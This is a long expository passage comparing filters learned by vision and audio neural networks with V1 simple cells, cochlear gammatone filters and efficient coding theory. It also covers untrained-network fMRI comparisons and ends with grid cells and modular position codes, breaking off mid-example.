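Photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, and edges occur at every position. A filter that is useful in one corner of the picture is useful in the others, so a convolutional network needs only one copy of it. The network can use its 96 filters for different orientations, stripe widths and colours. The sparse coding model of Olshausen and Field, by contrast, had to learn separate features for different positions within the patch. The small window also limits how far a filter can extend, but cutting off a wave at the window's border does not make it a Gabor function.

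Learning Gabor-like filters hardly depends on object categories. In 2020, Yuki Asano and colleagues trained networks without labels on heavily distorted crops of a single image. The first few layers were about as useful as those learned from millions of labelled images, apparently because one busy photograph contains enough edges.

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, analysed what this favours in a linear network that has to reproduce patches of natural images. The perfect solution is to copy every pixel, and nothing in the task rewards one pattern over another. The network nevertheless learned the principal components of the images one after another, in order of their variance. With a single layer of weights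 that start at zero, the share of component $i$ that the network reproduces after training time $t$ is

$$s_i(t) = 1 - e^{-k_i t}$$

where the rate $k_i$ is larger for components with more variance. For example, if one component has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.1, the network reproduces 86% of the first and 18% of the second at time 2. At time 50 it reproduces more than 99% of both. Training always stops at some point, so the network remains more sensitive to the common patterns. In natural images these are the coarse ones, and the finest stripes that the model could detect became finer almost linearly with training, as they do with age in children.

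Benjamin and colleagues found a similar bias in full-sized classifiers, including two convolutional networks and vision transformers. All were most sensitive to small changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. When the team trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity rose at the diagonals and fell at horizontal and vertical, but some of the original preference remained. The team traced part of the remainder to the square grid on which some networks pool their outputs. Hue gave a cleaner result because the grid does not affect it. When all the hues in the training images were shifted by 90 degrees, sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

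These experiments explain which patterns a network is sensitive to, but not the shape of its filters. The linear network's principal components fill the whole patch, so something else has to confine the stripes. Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in windows, to distinguish two kinds of synthetic image. Localised receptive fields appeared when the images had sharp local structure of the kind edges produce, but not when they were Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels and no edges. Only a nonlinear network can exploit this extra structure. Sparse coding and independent component analysis also rely on it, so a classifier can learn similar filters without an explicit penalty.

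### Small networks without Gabor filters

Gabor-like filters do not appear in every trained network. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules in one small convolutional network. The training used 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and was repeated with five random seeds.

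The first rule was backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates each weight's share of the error by sending the error backwards through the connections that carried the signal forwards. Neurons have no obvious way of doing this, and the other rules avoid it. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. Predictive coding adjusts each layer to reduce its own prediction errors, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes a connection according to which of two units fired first. Predictive coding and STDP trained only the convolutional layers, and backpropagation trained the final classifying layers. A fifth copy of the network kept its random starting weights.

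In all five versions, the first-layer filters looked like small patches of opposing colours and were not Gabor-like. As a rough measure, Leutenegger divided the highest peak in each filter's frequency spectrum by the spectrum's mean. Filters trained with backpropagation scored slightly higher than those with random weights, but the spread between filters was about twice that difference.

| Condition | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Spectral peak | Similarity to human V1 |
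|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 1.73 | 0.053 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 1.79 | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 1.99 | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 1.73 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 1.82 | 0.009 |

Leutenegger attributes the missing stripes to training on CIFAR-10, but the size of the filters is probably at least as important. They cover 3 by 3 pixels, which leaves room for an edge or a single thin line but not for several stripes under a smooth envelope. AlexNet's first-layer filters cover 11 by 11. The comparison therefore shows that a network can classify well without Gabor filters in its first layer, but provides little evidence on whether these learning rules could produce them in a larger window.

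### The untrained network and human V1

The last column of the table, which attracted more attention than the filters, comes from representational similarity analysis with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Three people had viewed 720 photographs of objects in the scanner. Leutenegger resized the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, ran them through each network and averaged every first-layer filter's output over the image. The untrained network's distances between images resembled those in V1 more than any trained network's did. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) had also reported that untrained convolutional networks can rival trained ones as models of visual cortex. If that holds for V1, much of the match between networks and early vision comes from the architecture and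 little from learning.

All the scores are very low. One person's distances correlate with the average of the other two people's at only 0.051, so the data cannot distinguish good models well. In a second paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger reduced each photograph to its mean brightness. This measure scored 0.054, slightly higher than the untrained network.

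The same paper tested the effect of image size. Training had used images 32 pixels wide. On test photographs of the same width, the untrained network scored 0.045 and the trained one 0.046. The gap between them appeared only with larger inputs. A gap of 0.035 remained after the photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged again, so fine detail was not the cause.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traces the untrained networks' lead to a step in preparing the fMRI data. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and some voxels respond more than others to every image. If this common profile stays in the data, the response to an image is roughly the profile multiplied by an overall amplitude, plus a smaller part specific to the image. Any two images that drive V1 strongly then produce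 similar response patterns, whatever they show, and the table of distances between patterns mostly reflects amplitude. In V1 this amplitude follows the contrast in the image.

The network's units also have a common profile, with some responding more than others to every photograph. This profile dominated the distances in the untrained network more than in the trained one. Both networks tracked the brain's amplitude about equally well, image by image, but amplitude made up a larger share of the untrained network's table and the brain's table than of the trained network's. This raised the untrained network's score.

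Leutenegger checked the explanation on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed photographs of scenes. Before loading the raw responses, he predicted that the untrained network would also score higher on them. The next table shows the untrained network's V1 score minus the score of the network trained by backpropagation.

| Scaling of each voxel's responses | Object photographs, 3 people | Natural scenes, 8 people |
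|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Standardised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Standardised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The second row differs between the datasets because each person saw all 720 object photographs in one scanning session. Standardising over the whole experiment did not remove that session's profile. The natural scenes were spread over 30 sessions, and no common profile remained.

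Ridge regression avoids this problem because it fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the common profile. With this method, the trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets and in all eight people who viewed the natural scenes. When Leutenegger averaged the first layer's outputs within each square of a 4 by 4 grid, the typical correlation between predicted and measured responses to the scenes was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Leutenegger also tested six well-known architectures trained on ImageNet. On the natural scenes, training brought each of them closer to V1, even when measured with representational similarity analysis.

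Leutenegger has added notes to both earlier papers to say that the result is not robust. Three findings remain unexplained. First, when the analysis uses straight-line distances between patterns instead of correlations, the untrained network keeps a small lead under every scaling on the object photographs, but not on the natural scenes. A profile common to all the patterns cannot cause this, because it cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another. Second, a small part of the lead on the object photographs survives after he removes the effect of amplitude from both tables of distances. Third, the link between the brain's amplitude and the contrast in the image depends on the scaling. For the natural scenes, it is positive with unscaled responses and negative after standardising within each session. The papers also don't test whether the same scaling step affected the two earlier teams'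 results, which came from other networks and data.

The trained network's advantage is modest. A model that used only the mean brightness and local contrast in each of the 16 squares, 32 numbers in all, scored 0.417 on the natural scenes and beat both networks, which supplied 512 numbers. On the object photographs, a bank of Gabor filters did worse than the networks. This is hardly evidence against Gabor tuning in V1, which single-cell recordings show directly. Each voxel pools a very large number of neurons with different preferred orientations, so its response mostly reflects how much contrast there is and where.

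### Eight recurring filters in depthwise networks

An ordinary convolutional layer filters the image and mixes its channels in a single operation, where a channel is the map of one unit type's outputs. A depthwise-separable layer first applies one small filter to each channel separately, then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position. With 96 channels and filters of 7 by 7 pixels, this reduces the number of weights from about 452,000 to about 14,000. It also makes the filters easier to study, because the first step contains all the spatial structure and each filter is a two-dimensional picture.

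Zahra Babaiee and colleagues collected millions of such filters from trained networks and grouped them by shape. The filters fell into a few clusters that resembled Gaussian functions and their derivatives, and this pattern held at all depths and across architectures and datasets. The team then used a stepwise search in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent network of this type, to reduce the collection to eight "master key filters" without much loss of performance.

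*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) fits a formula to each of the eight filters. One is a Gaussian blob, which smooths its input. Another sharpens the input by subtracting a Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. Two are first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. The other four are also first derivatives, but at a very fine scale and centred about half a pixel from the middle of the window.

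Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced the network's learned filters with the eight formulas and trained it on ImageNet. It was almost as accurate as with filters learned from scratch. Formulas matched to the width of the learned filters worked better than formulas matched pixel by pixel, and letting the network adjust the widths by backpropagation improved accuracy only slightly.

Eight filters can suffice partly because the mixing step supplies what they lack. Take the first derivatives of a Gaussian $G$ in the two directions. If the layer applies both to the same map, the sum

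$$\cos\theta\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial x} + \sin\theta\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial y}$$

is exactly the derivative in the direction $\theta$. A weighted sum of two channels can therefore detect an edge of any orientation, and a separate filter for each orientation would be redundant. No finite set of Gabor functions has this property exactly.

Of the two formulas proposed for simple cells, Gaussian derivatives better describe the filters in these networks. None of the eight filters has a row of several stripes, unlike many of AlexNet's first-layer filters. The eight are only loosely comparable to V1 cells, however. In ConvNeXt, an ordinary convolutional layer receives the image, and the eight filters work on later feature maps. The sharpening filter has the centre-surround shape of cells in the retina and the relay, and two of the eight have no preferred orientation. The successful replacement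 also doesn't show that these eight formulas are necessary, because the mixing weights could adapt to other filters that span similar patterns.

### High-low frequency detectors

Physiologists had described all these patterns before anyone found them in a network, but a few other features were found in networks first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1, about a third of the way through the network, that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. The discovery was unexpected. The units often respond where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's feathers against out-of-focus leaves, but also where the texture changes within one object.

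Several methods support this description. Images optimised to activate the units and the photographs that activate them most both contain a fine pattern next to a coarse one. The team also made artificial images with a different frequency on each half and rotated them. Each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen together covered the full circle.

High-low frequency detectors all receive input from the same two groups of units in the preceding layers, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture, both mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector is excited by the fine group on one side and the coarse group on the other, and inhibited by each group on the opposite side. The detectors differ only in how these inputs are arranged. In the following layer, they contribute mainly to units that mark object boundaries, which usually respond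 regardless of which side has the finer texture.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Where the team analysed the wiring, the detectors again combined a fine and a coarse component. All of these networks are convolutional and most were trained on ImageNet, but a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also had some candidate detectors.

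Interpretability researchers have since pointed to a possible counterpart in mice. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues used a predictive network to design images for neurons in mouse V1, as Edgar Walker's team had done. They looked for a set of images for each neuron rather than a single best one. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while all driving the neuron strongly. Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. In one part, a texture could shift in phase, moving its stripes or spots, without weakening the response. The other part required a fixed pattern. When the team showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded strongly, as predicted. In natural photographs that drove these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to coincide with an object boundary at which the spatial frequency changed.

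This supports a resemblance in tuning and perhaps in function, since both kinds of unit could help find boundaries that brightness alone does not reveal. It does not show that they detect the same feature. The network's units respond to many patterns on both sides as long as one side is finer, whereas the mouse neurons are tuned to a particular pattern in one part of their receptive field. Ding and colleagues selected for varied images that excite a neuron, and found the difference in frequency when they analysed the images afterwards. A more direct test would be to show mice the artificial images from the InceptionV1 study, varying the frequencies and the orientation independently. Nobody has yet shown that the mouse neurons receive input from two shared groups of cells, one for fine textures and one for coarse.

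Selectivity for blur is a related case, found in the usual order, first in brains and then in networks. Physiologists found neurons in the visual cortex of macaques that respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones, and Entezari and Bair (2019) then presented similar shapes to AlexNet. A substantial number of its units, mostly in the early and middle layers, preferred the blurred versions, and these units were of several kinds. Because Entezari and Bair were looking for blur-selective units, their result is weaker evidence of convergence than a feature that two groups discover independently.

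### The level of the match

In convolutional networks with large enough filters, trained on natural photographs, individual first-layer units often have striped, oriented receptive fields like those of V1 simple cells in cats and monkeys. The resemblance is mostly qualitative. Many macaque cells have broad, blob-shaped receptive fields with faint flanks, so a convincing match would need the same mixture of shapes in the network, as well as a few clear Gabor-like filters. It would also have to account for colour units, which make up about 42% of the first layer in InceptionV1.

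The population geometry is much less certain. Training brought the network's first layer closer to human V1 when the common profile was removed from the fMRI analysis, but brightness and contrast predicted the V1 responses better than the network. Recordings from many single neurons could still show something different.

The clearest parallel in mechanism is in the second layer of InceptionV1, where complex Gabor units combine simpler filters much as complex cells do in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. The filters arise differently in the network and the brain, however. AlexNet's designers made all positions in the image share the same weights, so the network learned each filter from errors at every position at once. Neurons in V1 that serve different parts of the visual field have separate connections, so each must acquire its own filter.

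## Frequency analysis in the ear and in networks trained on sound

Sound reaches the eardrum as a single quantity, air pressure, that changes over time. The cochlea, a coiled tube of fluid in the inner ear, separates it into frequency bands before any neuron fires. The basilar membrane runs along the tube, narrow and stiff near the entrance and wide and flexible at the far end. A sound sends a wave along the membrane, which peaks near the entrance for high frequencies and near the far end for low ones. Hair cells on the membrane turn its motion into electrical signals, and each fibre of the auditory nerve carries the signal from one place. Each fibre therefore acts as a band-pass filter, responding only to frequencies near its own centre frequency.

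The cochlea performs only a rough Fourier decomposition. Fourier analysis compares a stretch of sound with waves that last for the whole stretch, so it separates high frequencies as finely as low ones. The cochlea's filters respond for a few milliseconds, and those for high frequencies have the briefest responses and the widest bands. The filters also change with the sound. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the outer hair cells, which use metabolic energy to adjust the cochlea's response to its input. Tuning is sharper for faint sounds than for loud ones.

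### The gammatone filter

The gammatone function is the usual approximation of a cochlear filter's response to a click:

$$g(t) = t^{\,n-1}\,e^{-2\pi b t}\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi), \qquad t \ge 0$$

Like a Gabor function, it is a sinusoid under an envelope, but this envelope rises quickly and decays slowly. It is zero before the click because a physical filter cannot respond to a sound that hasn't arrived. The order $n$ is usually 4, $f$ is the centre frequency and $b$ sets the bandwidth. For human hearing, engineers commonly set $b$ to 1.019 times the bandwidth that Brian Glasberg and Brian Moore estimated from listening experiments in 1990, which is $24.7 + 0.108f$ in hertz.

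| | Low filter | High filter |
|---|---|---|
| Centre frequency | 200 Hz | 4,000 Hz |
| Bandwidth | 46 Hz | 457 Hz |
| Sharpness (centre frequency divided by bandwidth) | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Time from click to peak of envelope | 10.1 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Spread in time | 4.5 ms | 0.45 ms |
| Spread in frequency | 21 Hz | 208 Hz |

The spreads are standard deviations of the squared envelope and the squared spectrum, as in Daugman's limit. For $n = 4$ they equal $\sqrt{7}/(4\pi b)$ and $b/\sqrt{5}$, so their product is about 0.094 for any $b$. This is only 18% above the minimum of $1/4\pi$, which the complex Gabor function reaches.

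A tone 50 Hz above a filter's centre frequency produces 22% of the maximum response in the low filter and 98% in the high one, so the high filter hardly distinguishes it from a tone at the centre. The high filter is better, however, at separating two clicks 3 milliseconds apart. By the time its response to the second click peaks, its response to the first has fallen to 1% of its own peak. In the low filter, the response to the first click is still at 90%, and the two clicks merge.

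A wavelet analysis uses stretched and squeezed copies of one filter, so each filter's bandwidth is proportional to its centre frequency. Between the two filters in the table, the centre frequency grows twentyfold but the bandwidth only tenfold. The ear therefore lies between a wavelet analysis and a Fourier analysis, in which all filters have the same bandwidth.

### Efficient codes for different sounds

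In *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, Lewicki (2002) asked whether this arrangement suits the sounds animals hear. He applied independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski had used on photographs, to segments of sound a few milliseconds long, without using any measurements of the ear.

The filters depended on the sounds. According to *The Efficient Coding of Speech*, which reviews the result, brief environmental sounds such as breaking branches and dripping water gave wavelet-like filters, localised in both time and frequency. Animal vocalisations gave Fourier-like filters, localised in frequency but not in time. Here "Fourier-like" describes the shape of the filters, not a code made of phases. The filters closely matched recordings from the auditory nerve when the sounds were either a mixture of brief environmental sounds and vocalisations, or human speech, which also combines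 harmonic and transient sounds.

A snapping branch releases energy at many frequencies within a few milliseconds. A few brief filters at the right moment can describe it, whereas a description with long filters would need almost all of them at once. An animal's call sustains a few sharp frequencies for much longer, so a handful of long filters can describe it. DeWeese, in *Neurobiology*, compares choosing filters to choosing four words to describe instruments. "Guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard" work well for a rock band, but "woodwind", "brass", "percussion" and "string" are better for an orchestra.

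The match with the mixture is weaker evidence than it first appears, because adjusting the mixture's proportions could put the filters almost anywhere between the two extremes. Speech leaves less room for adjustment, but the ears of cats and other mammals did not evolve to hear it. Lewicki proposed that speech instead evolved to suit the ear.

### Learned kernels and recordings from cats

Because Lewicki's method cut sound into blocks of fixed length, it needed several copies of each brief filter to cover different moments within a block. These copies crowded the high frequencies and distorted the spacing of the filters. In 2004 Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, dispensed with the blocks and described the whole sound as

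$$x(t) = \sum_m \sum_i s_i^m\,\phi_m(t-\tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $\phi_m$ is a short waveform called a kernel, which can occur at any time $\tau_i^m$ with any strength $s_i^m$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Smith and Lewicki interpret each occurrence as the combined spikes of a small group of nerve fibres. To encode a sound, the algorithm finds the kernel and time that give the greatest overlap with the sound, records them, subtracts that kernel and repeats the search on what is left. It stops when the overlap falls below a threshold. The kernels then change by much the same rule as the features in sparse coding, and also lengthen or shorten as needed.

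Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise and trained them on recorded sentences. The kernels became sinusoids with a sharp attack and a gradual decay, like gammatones. For comparison, they used recordings from single fibres of the cat's auditory nerve. Physiologists estimate a fibre's filter by playing noise and averaging the stretches of sound that came just before each spike. If the spikes occur at times $t_1,\dots,t_N$, the estimate is

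$$h(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x(t_i-\tau)$$

This works only where spikes are synchronized with the individual cycles of the sound, up to a few thousand hertz. Of the 30 kernels, 25 had a correlation above 0.8 with a recorded filter, and the other five were above 0.5.

Smith and Lewicki paired each kernel with its best-matching recorded filter and aligned the two by hand, which raises the correlations. The comparison of whole populations is less open to this objection. The kernels' bandwidths grew with centre frequency at about the same rate as those of the nerve fibres, and their centre frequencies followed the roughly logarithmic spacing of the cochlea. The asymmetry has two possible explanations. The algorithm could have learned it from natural sounds, many of which start suddenly and fade, but a mechanical resonator would ring in the same way whatever sounds it had evolved to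 hear.

At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, which allows only a coarse description of the sound, the learned code reproduced speech with about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes. Above 60 kilobits per second, the Fourier and wavelet codes did much better.

In *Efficient auditory coding*, Smith and Lewicki (2006) extended the approach from speech to natural sounds and again found kernels resembling the cat's cochlear filters. In Innovations Report's *Scientists show brain uses optimal code for sound*, they say the best codes for speech and natural sounds are the same, given a suitable combination of sounds. Their earlier kernels for music lasted longer than those for speech and captured harmonics better than gammatones did.

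The same voices can give different filters depending on where they are recorded. Terashima and Furukawa (2018), in *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment*, used clean recordings of speech to reproduce Lewicki's match to auditory nerve fibres. When they used voices recorded in natural environments, the filters were much more sharply tuned than the fibres. Adding simulated reverberation to clean speech reproduced this mismatch, apparently because echoes smear the waveform over a few milliseconds. This is a serious problem for the original argument, since reverberant sound is closer than a studio recording to what ears receive. Either the ear is not optimal for such sounds by this criterion, or the criterion leaves out something important, such as what animals use hearing for.

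Estimates of the ear's tuning also depend on how it is measured. *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* summarises tuning by an exponent $\beta$, where sharpness grows with frequency $f$ as $f^{\beta}$. An exponent of 0 corresponds to a wavelet analysis and 1 to a Fourier analysis. The paper reports exponents of 0.7 to 0.8 for filters learned from speech and about 0.6 for physiological measurements in mammals. Glasberg and Moore's formula for human listeners implies an exponent below 0.1 between 1 and 8 kHz, which is almost a wavelet analysis. Researchers still disagree about how much sharper human tuning is than that of other mammals, so the agreement between speech and the human ear remains uncertain.

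### Early networks trained on waveforms

Speech recognition systems traditionally receive a spectrogram instead of the waveform. The first stage usually computes a Fourier transform in windows of 25 milliseconds, pools the result into frequency bands, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale of perceived pitch, so they are wider at high frequencies. During the 2010s several teams replaced this stage with a convolutional layer that works directly on the waveform.

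These layers generally learned band-pass filters, with more at low frequencies than at high ones, as in the ear. In *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016), the centre frequencies rose almost exponentially from filter to filter, and most were below 2.5 kHz. *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a similar bank of filters. Many of them are time-shifted copies of one another, much like the filters of different phase in the energy model of complex cells.

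*Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compared the spacing of learned filters with the mel scale. Starting from random weights, the networks learned roughly logarithmic scales on two collections of read English, with even more filters at low frequencies than the mel scale has. With 40 learned filters, the share of words that the network got wrong fell from 11.9% to 11.2% on the harder LibriSpeech audiobook recordings and stayed at about 3.4% on the clean ones.

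The training sounds also influence which frequencies a classifier's filters cover, as they do for an efficient code, although the two methods optimise different things. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) trained the same kind of network on music, speech and everyday acoustic scenes. More of the filters covered low frequencies after training on music than after training on speech, and the filters were most concentrated at low frequencies after training on scenes.

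### Learned and fixed filters in later speech models

The ear-like spacing also depends on the architecture. Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, examined the first stage of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model from Facebook. The model's first-layer filters have broad bands and roughly even spacing in hertz, and about a quarter have their peak at one end of the frequency range. The filters were much the same whether the network learned from unlabelled speech or from transcripts. Each covers only 10 samples, or 0.6 milliseconds, which is too short to separate frequencies much less than 1,600 Hz apart. A second network in the study had 160-sample filters that resembled gammatones, with wider bands at higher frequencies.

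In the second network, switching off the five most selective of the 150 filters clearly reduced accuracy, but switching off the 20 least selective had no effect. The recogniser therefore relied on the ear-like filters, and the others were probably a by-product of imperfect training.

More recent tests show little benefit from learning the filters. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers with several front ends on 960 hours of audiobooks. The table gives the percentage of words each recogniser got wrong.

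| Front end | Clean speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mel bands with logarithm | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Fixed gammatone filters, then small 2D filters | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Learned filters, then small 2D filters | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 layers, trained from scratch | 2.9 | 6.3 |

The networks in the second and third rows differ only in their filters. Learning the filters from random weights gave almost the same accuracy as fixing them to gammatones, and the learned filters came to resemble gammatones. The mel front end was more accurate than both. The team suspects that the learned versions needed more varied distortions of the training audio. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, had obtained better results with stronger distortions.

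A network's resemblance to the ear is less informative when its designers built it in. LEAF, a learnable front end made of Gabor filters, has been influential in audio classification, but Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which its filters barely changed from their initial settings during training. Their own front end adjusts the sharpness of its filters as it processes sound, imitating the ear's outer hair cells. On a dataset with 50 classes of environmental sounds, it classified 65% correctly, compared with 50% when they removed the adaptation. It also beat LEAF on all eight of their datasets. This is evidence that the ear's adaptability is useful for such tasks, though the designers supplied the adaptation and the network did not learn it from training.

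Models that compress or generate audio can work well with filters that are much less frequency-selective than their architecture allows. *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) analysed EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio, whose encoders turn waveforms into sequences with far fewer time steps per second. A feature that depends on one second of sound could in principle separate frequencies 1 Hz apart. In the final layer of the three encoders, even the narrowest filters were 10 to 35 times broader than the limit set by the duration of sound they depend on.

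Lowering the signal's sampling rate also makes different frequencies coincide. At EnCodec's output rate of 150 values per second, for example, components at 200 and 350 Hz both appear at 50 Hz. In Cosme-Clifford's synthetic test sounds, roughly a third of the components shared an output frequency with another. These components may still be distinguishable, because they could activate different channels. Re-expressing the encoders' output in a set of Gabor functions, without retraining, brought the filters to within 1.5 to 3 times the limit and improved control over pitch. Much of the frequency information was therefore present but spread across units, as it could be in a vision transformer's patch embedding.

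*Self-Supervised Source-Filter Model of Speech Production* (2026) handles the trade-off between time and frequency resolution by using four window lengths in parallel. Short windows capture rapid movements of the vocal tract, and long ones resolve the harmonics of the voice. At each moment the network computes one blend of the four for the vocal tract and another for the voice source. In the cochlea, by contrast, a filter's duration depends mainly on its centre frequency.

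## Grid cells and the periodic code for position

The codes in the visual cortex and the ear encode signals that arrive at a sense organ. No sense organ measures where an animal is, so the brain has to work out the animal's position from landmarks or by path integration, which means adding up its movements since a known starting point.

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells, which are cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. The area where a place cell fires is called its firing field. In a small enclosure most place cells have only one field (Moser, 2018), and a few dozen of them give every spot its own combination of active cells.

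*Grid Cells and Spatial Maps in Entorhinal Cortex and Hippocampus* (Stensola and Moser, 2016) describes how the search for the source of this signal led to the medial entorhinal cortex. Place cells in one part of the hippocampus kept their fields after researchers removed the input from the neighbouring part, so the signal had to come from elsewhere. Entorhinal cells each had several fields, and according to Moser, recordings in larger enclosures showed that these fields were regularly arranged.

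Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). Each cell fired wherever the rat crossed a corner of a lattice of equilateral triangles that covered the whole floor. The pattern is usually called hexagonal because six firing fields surround each one. The lattice lined up with external landmarks but persisted without them, which led the team to suggest that it belongs to a map based on path integration. Physiologists have since reported similar cells in mice, bats, monkeys and humans, according to *Grid cells and cortical representation* (2014), though most of the evidence still comes from rodents.

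### Modules and conjunctive cells

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, single out four facts that a theory of grid cells should explain: grid cells fire in a hexagonal pattern, neighbouring cells have shifted copies of that pattern, the cells form several modules with different spacings, and some cells are tuned to both grid position and heading.

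Neighbouring grid cells often share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are offset. A group of such cells is called a grid module, and their lattices together cover the floor evenly. *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (Stensola, Stensola and colleagues, 2012) showed that spacing increases in steps. The team recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 in one animal. In a rat with 62 recorded grid cells, the spacings clustered around 39, 48, 65 and 98 cm. The team found at most four or five modules in any rat and estimated that the whole region holds fewer than ten. Modules overlap in the tissue, and about 37% of the locations along single recording tracks contained cells from more than one module.

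On average, each module's spacing was 1.42 times that of the next smaller one, but the ratio varies within an animal. The ratios in the rat above are 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51, and *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for individual pairs of modules. Modules can also change independently. Stensola and Moser report that when researchers moved one wall of an enclosure, all the cells in a module rescaled their lattices together, but different modules rescaled by different amounts.

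Conjunctive cells have a grid pattern but fire strongly only when the animal's head faces a particular direction. *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells* (Si, Romani and Tsodyks, 2014) places them in layers III, V and VI of the rat entorhinal cortex. Many grid cells in layer II respond only to position.

### A sum of three waves

*Hexagons all the way down* models an idealised grid cell as a sum of three plane waves, ripples with straight crests that run across the floor. With a threshold added to keep the firing rate from going negative, the formula is

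$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(\mathbf{k}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_0)\big) - c\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the animal's position, $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the centre of one firing field and $c$ is the threshold. The three vectors $\mathbf{k}_j$ point in directions 60 degrees apart, and each has length $2\pi/P$, where $P$ is the period of the waves.

Where three crests cross, the sum reaches its maximum of 3, and these points form the lattice. Halfway between two neighbouring fields, one wave is at a crest and two are at a trough, so the sum is −1. In the middle of each triangle all three waves are at −0.5, which gives the minimum of −1.5. The crests of each wave run along rows of fields. In a lattice of equilateral triangles with side $a$, these rows are $\sqrt{3}a/2$ apart, and therefore

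$$P = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,a \approx 0.87\,a$$

A grid spacing of 48 cm thus corresponds to waves with a period of about 42 cm.

The threshold determines the size of the fields. With $c = 0$, each field would be two thirds as wide as the spacing. Real grid cells tend to stop firing between fields, and their fields are typically well under half as wide as the spacing (Mathis, Stemmler and Herz, 2014, *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*). A threshold of 1.5 gives nearly round fields about 42% as wide as the spacing.

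The code is Fourier-like because a module represents position by phase. When the animal moves, the phase of each wave changes in proportion to the distance covered in that wave's direction. Two phases are enough to determine position within the lattice, because the middle one of the three wave vectors is the sum of the other two and its phase follows from theirs. The phases are implicit in which of the module's cells are active, rather than signaled by any single cell. Modules with other spacings represent phases for other periods.

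An individual grid cell's map is far from a pure wave because it consists of separate spots, and thresholding adds waves with shorter periods to the original three. Real lattices are also imperfect. Stensola and colleagues found that the six fields around a central one often formed an ellipse instead of a circle, with much the same distortion throughout a module. The published reviews of Dorrell and Whittington add that the fields of one cell differ systematically in peak firing rate, and that the cells of one module differ slightly in spacing and orientation.

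The formula describes the firing map, not how the brain produces it. *An isomorphic mapping hypothesis of the grid representation* mentions reports of cells that fire in bands across the room, the pattern a single thresholded wave would produce. But the attractor models described below produce the lattice without adding waves together.

### Combining modules

Like a single wave, one module leaves the animal's position ambiguous, but modules with other periods can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a track has numbered positions and three modules have periods of 3, 4 and 5. Each module has one cell for each phase, making 12 cells in all, and one cell per module is active at a time. At position 38, the active cell in each module is the one for the remainder when 38 is divided by that module's period.

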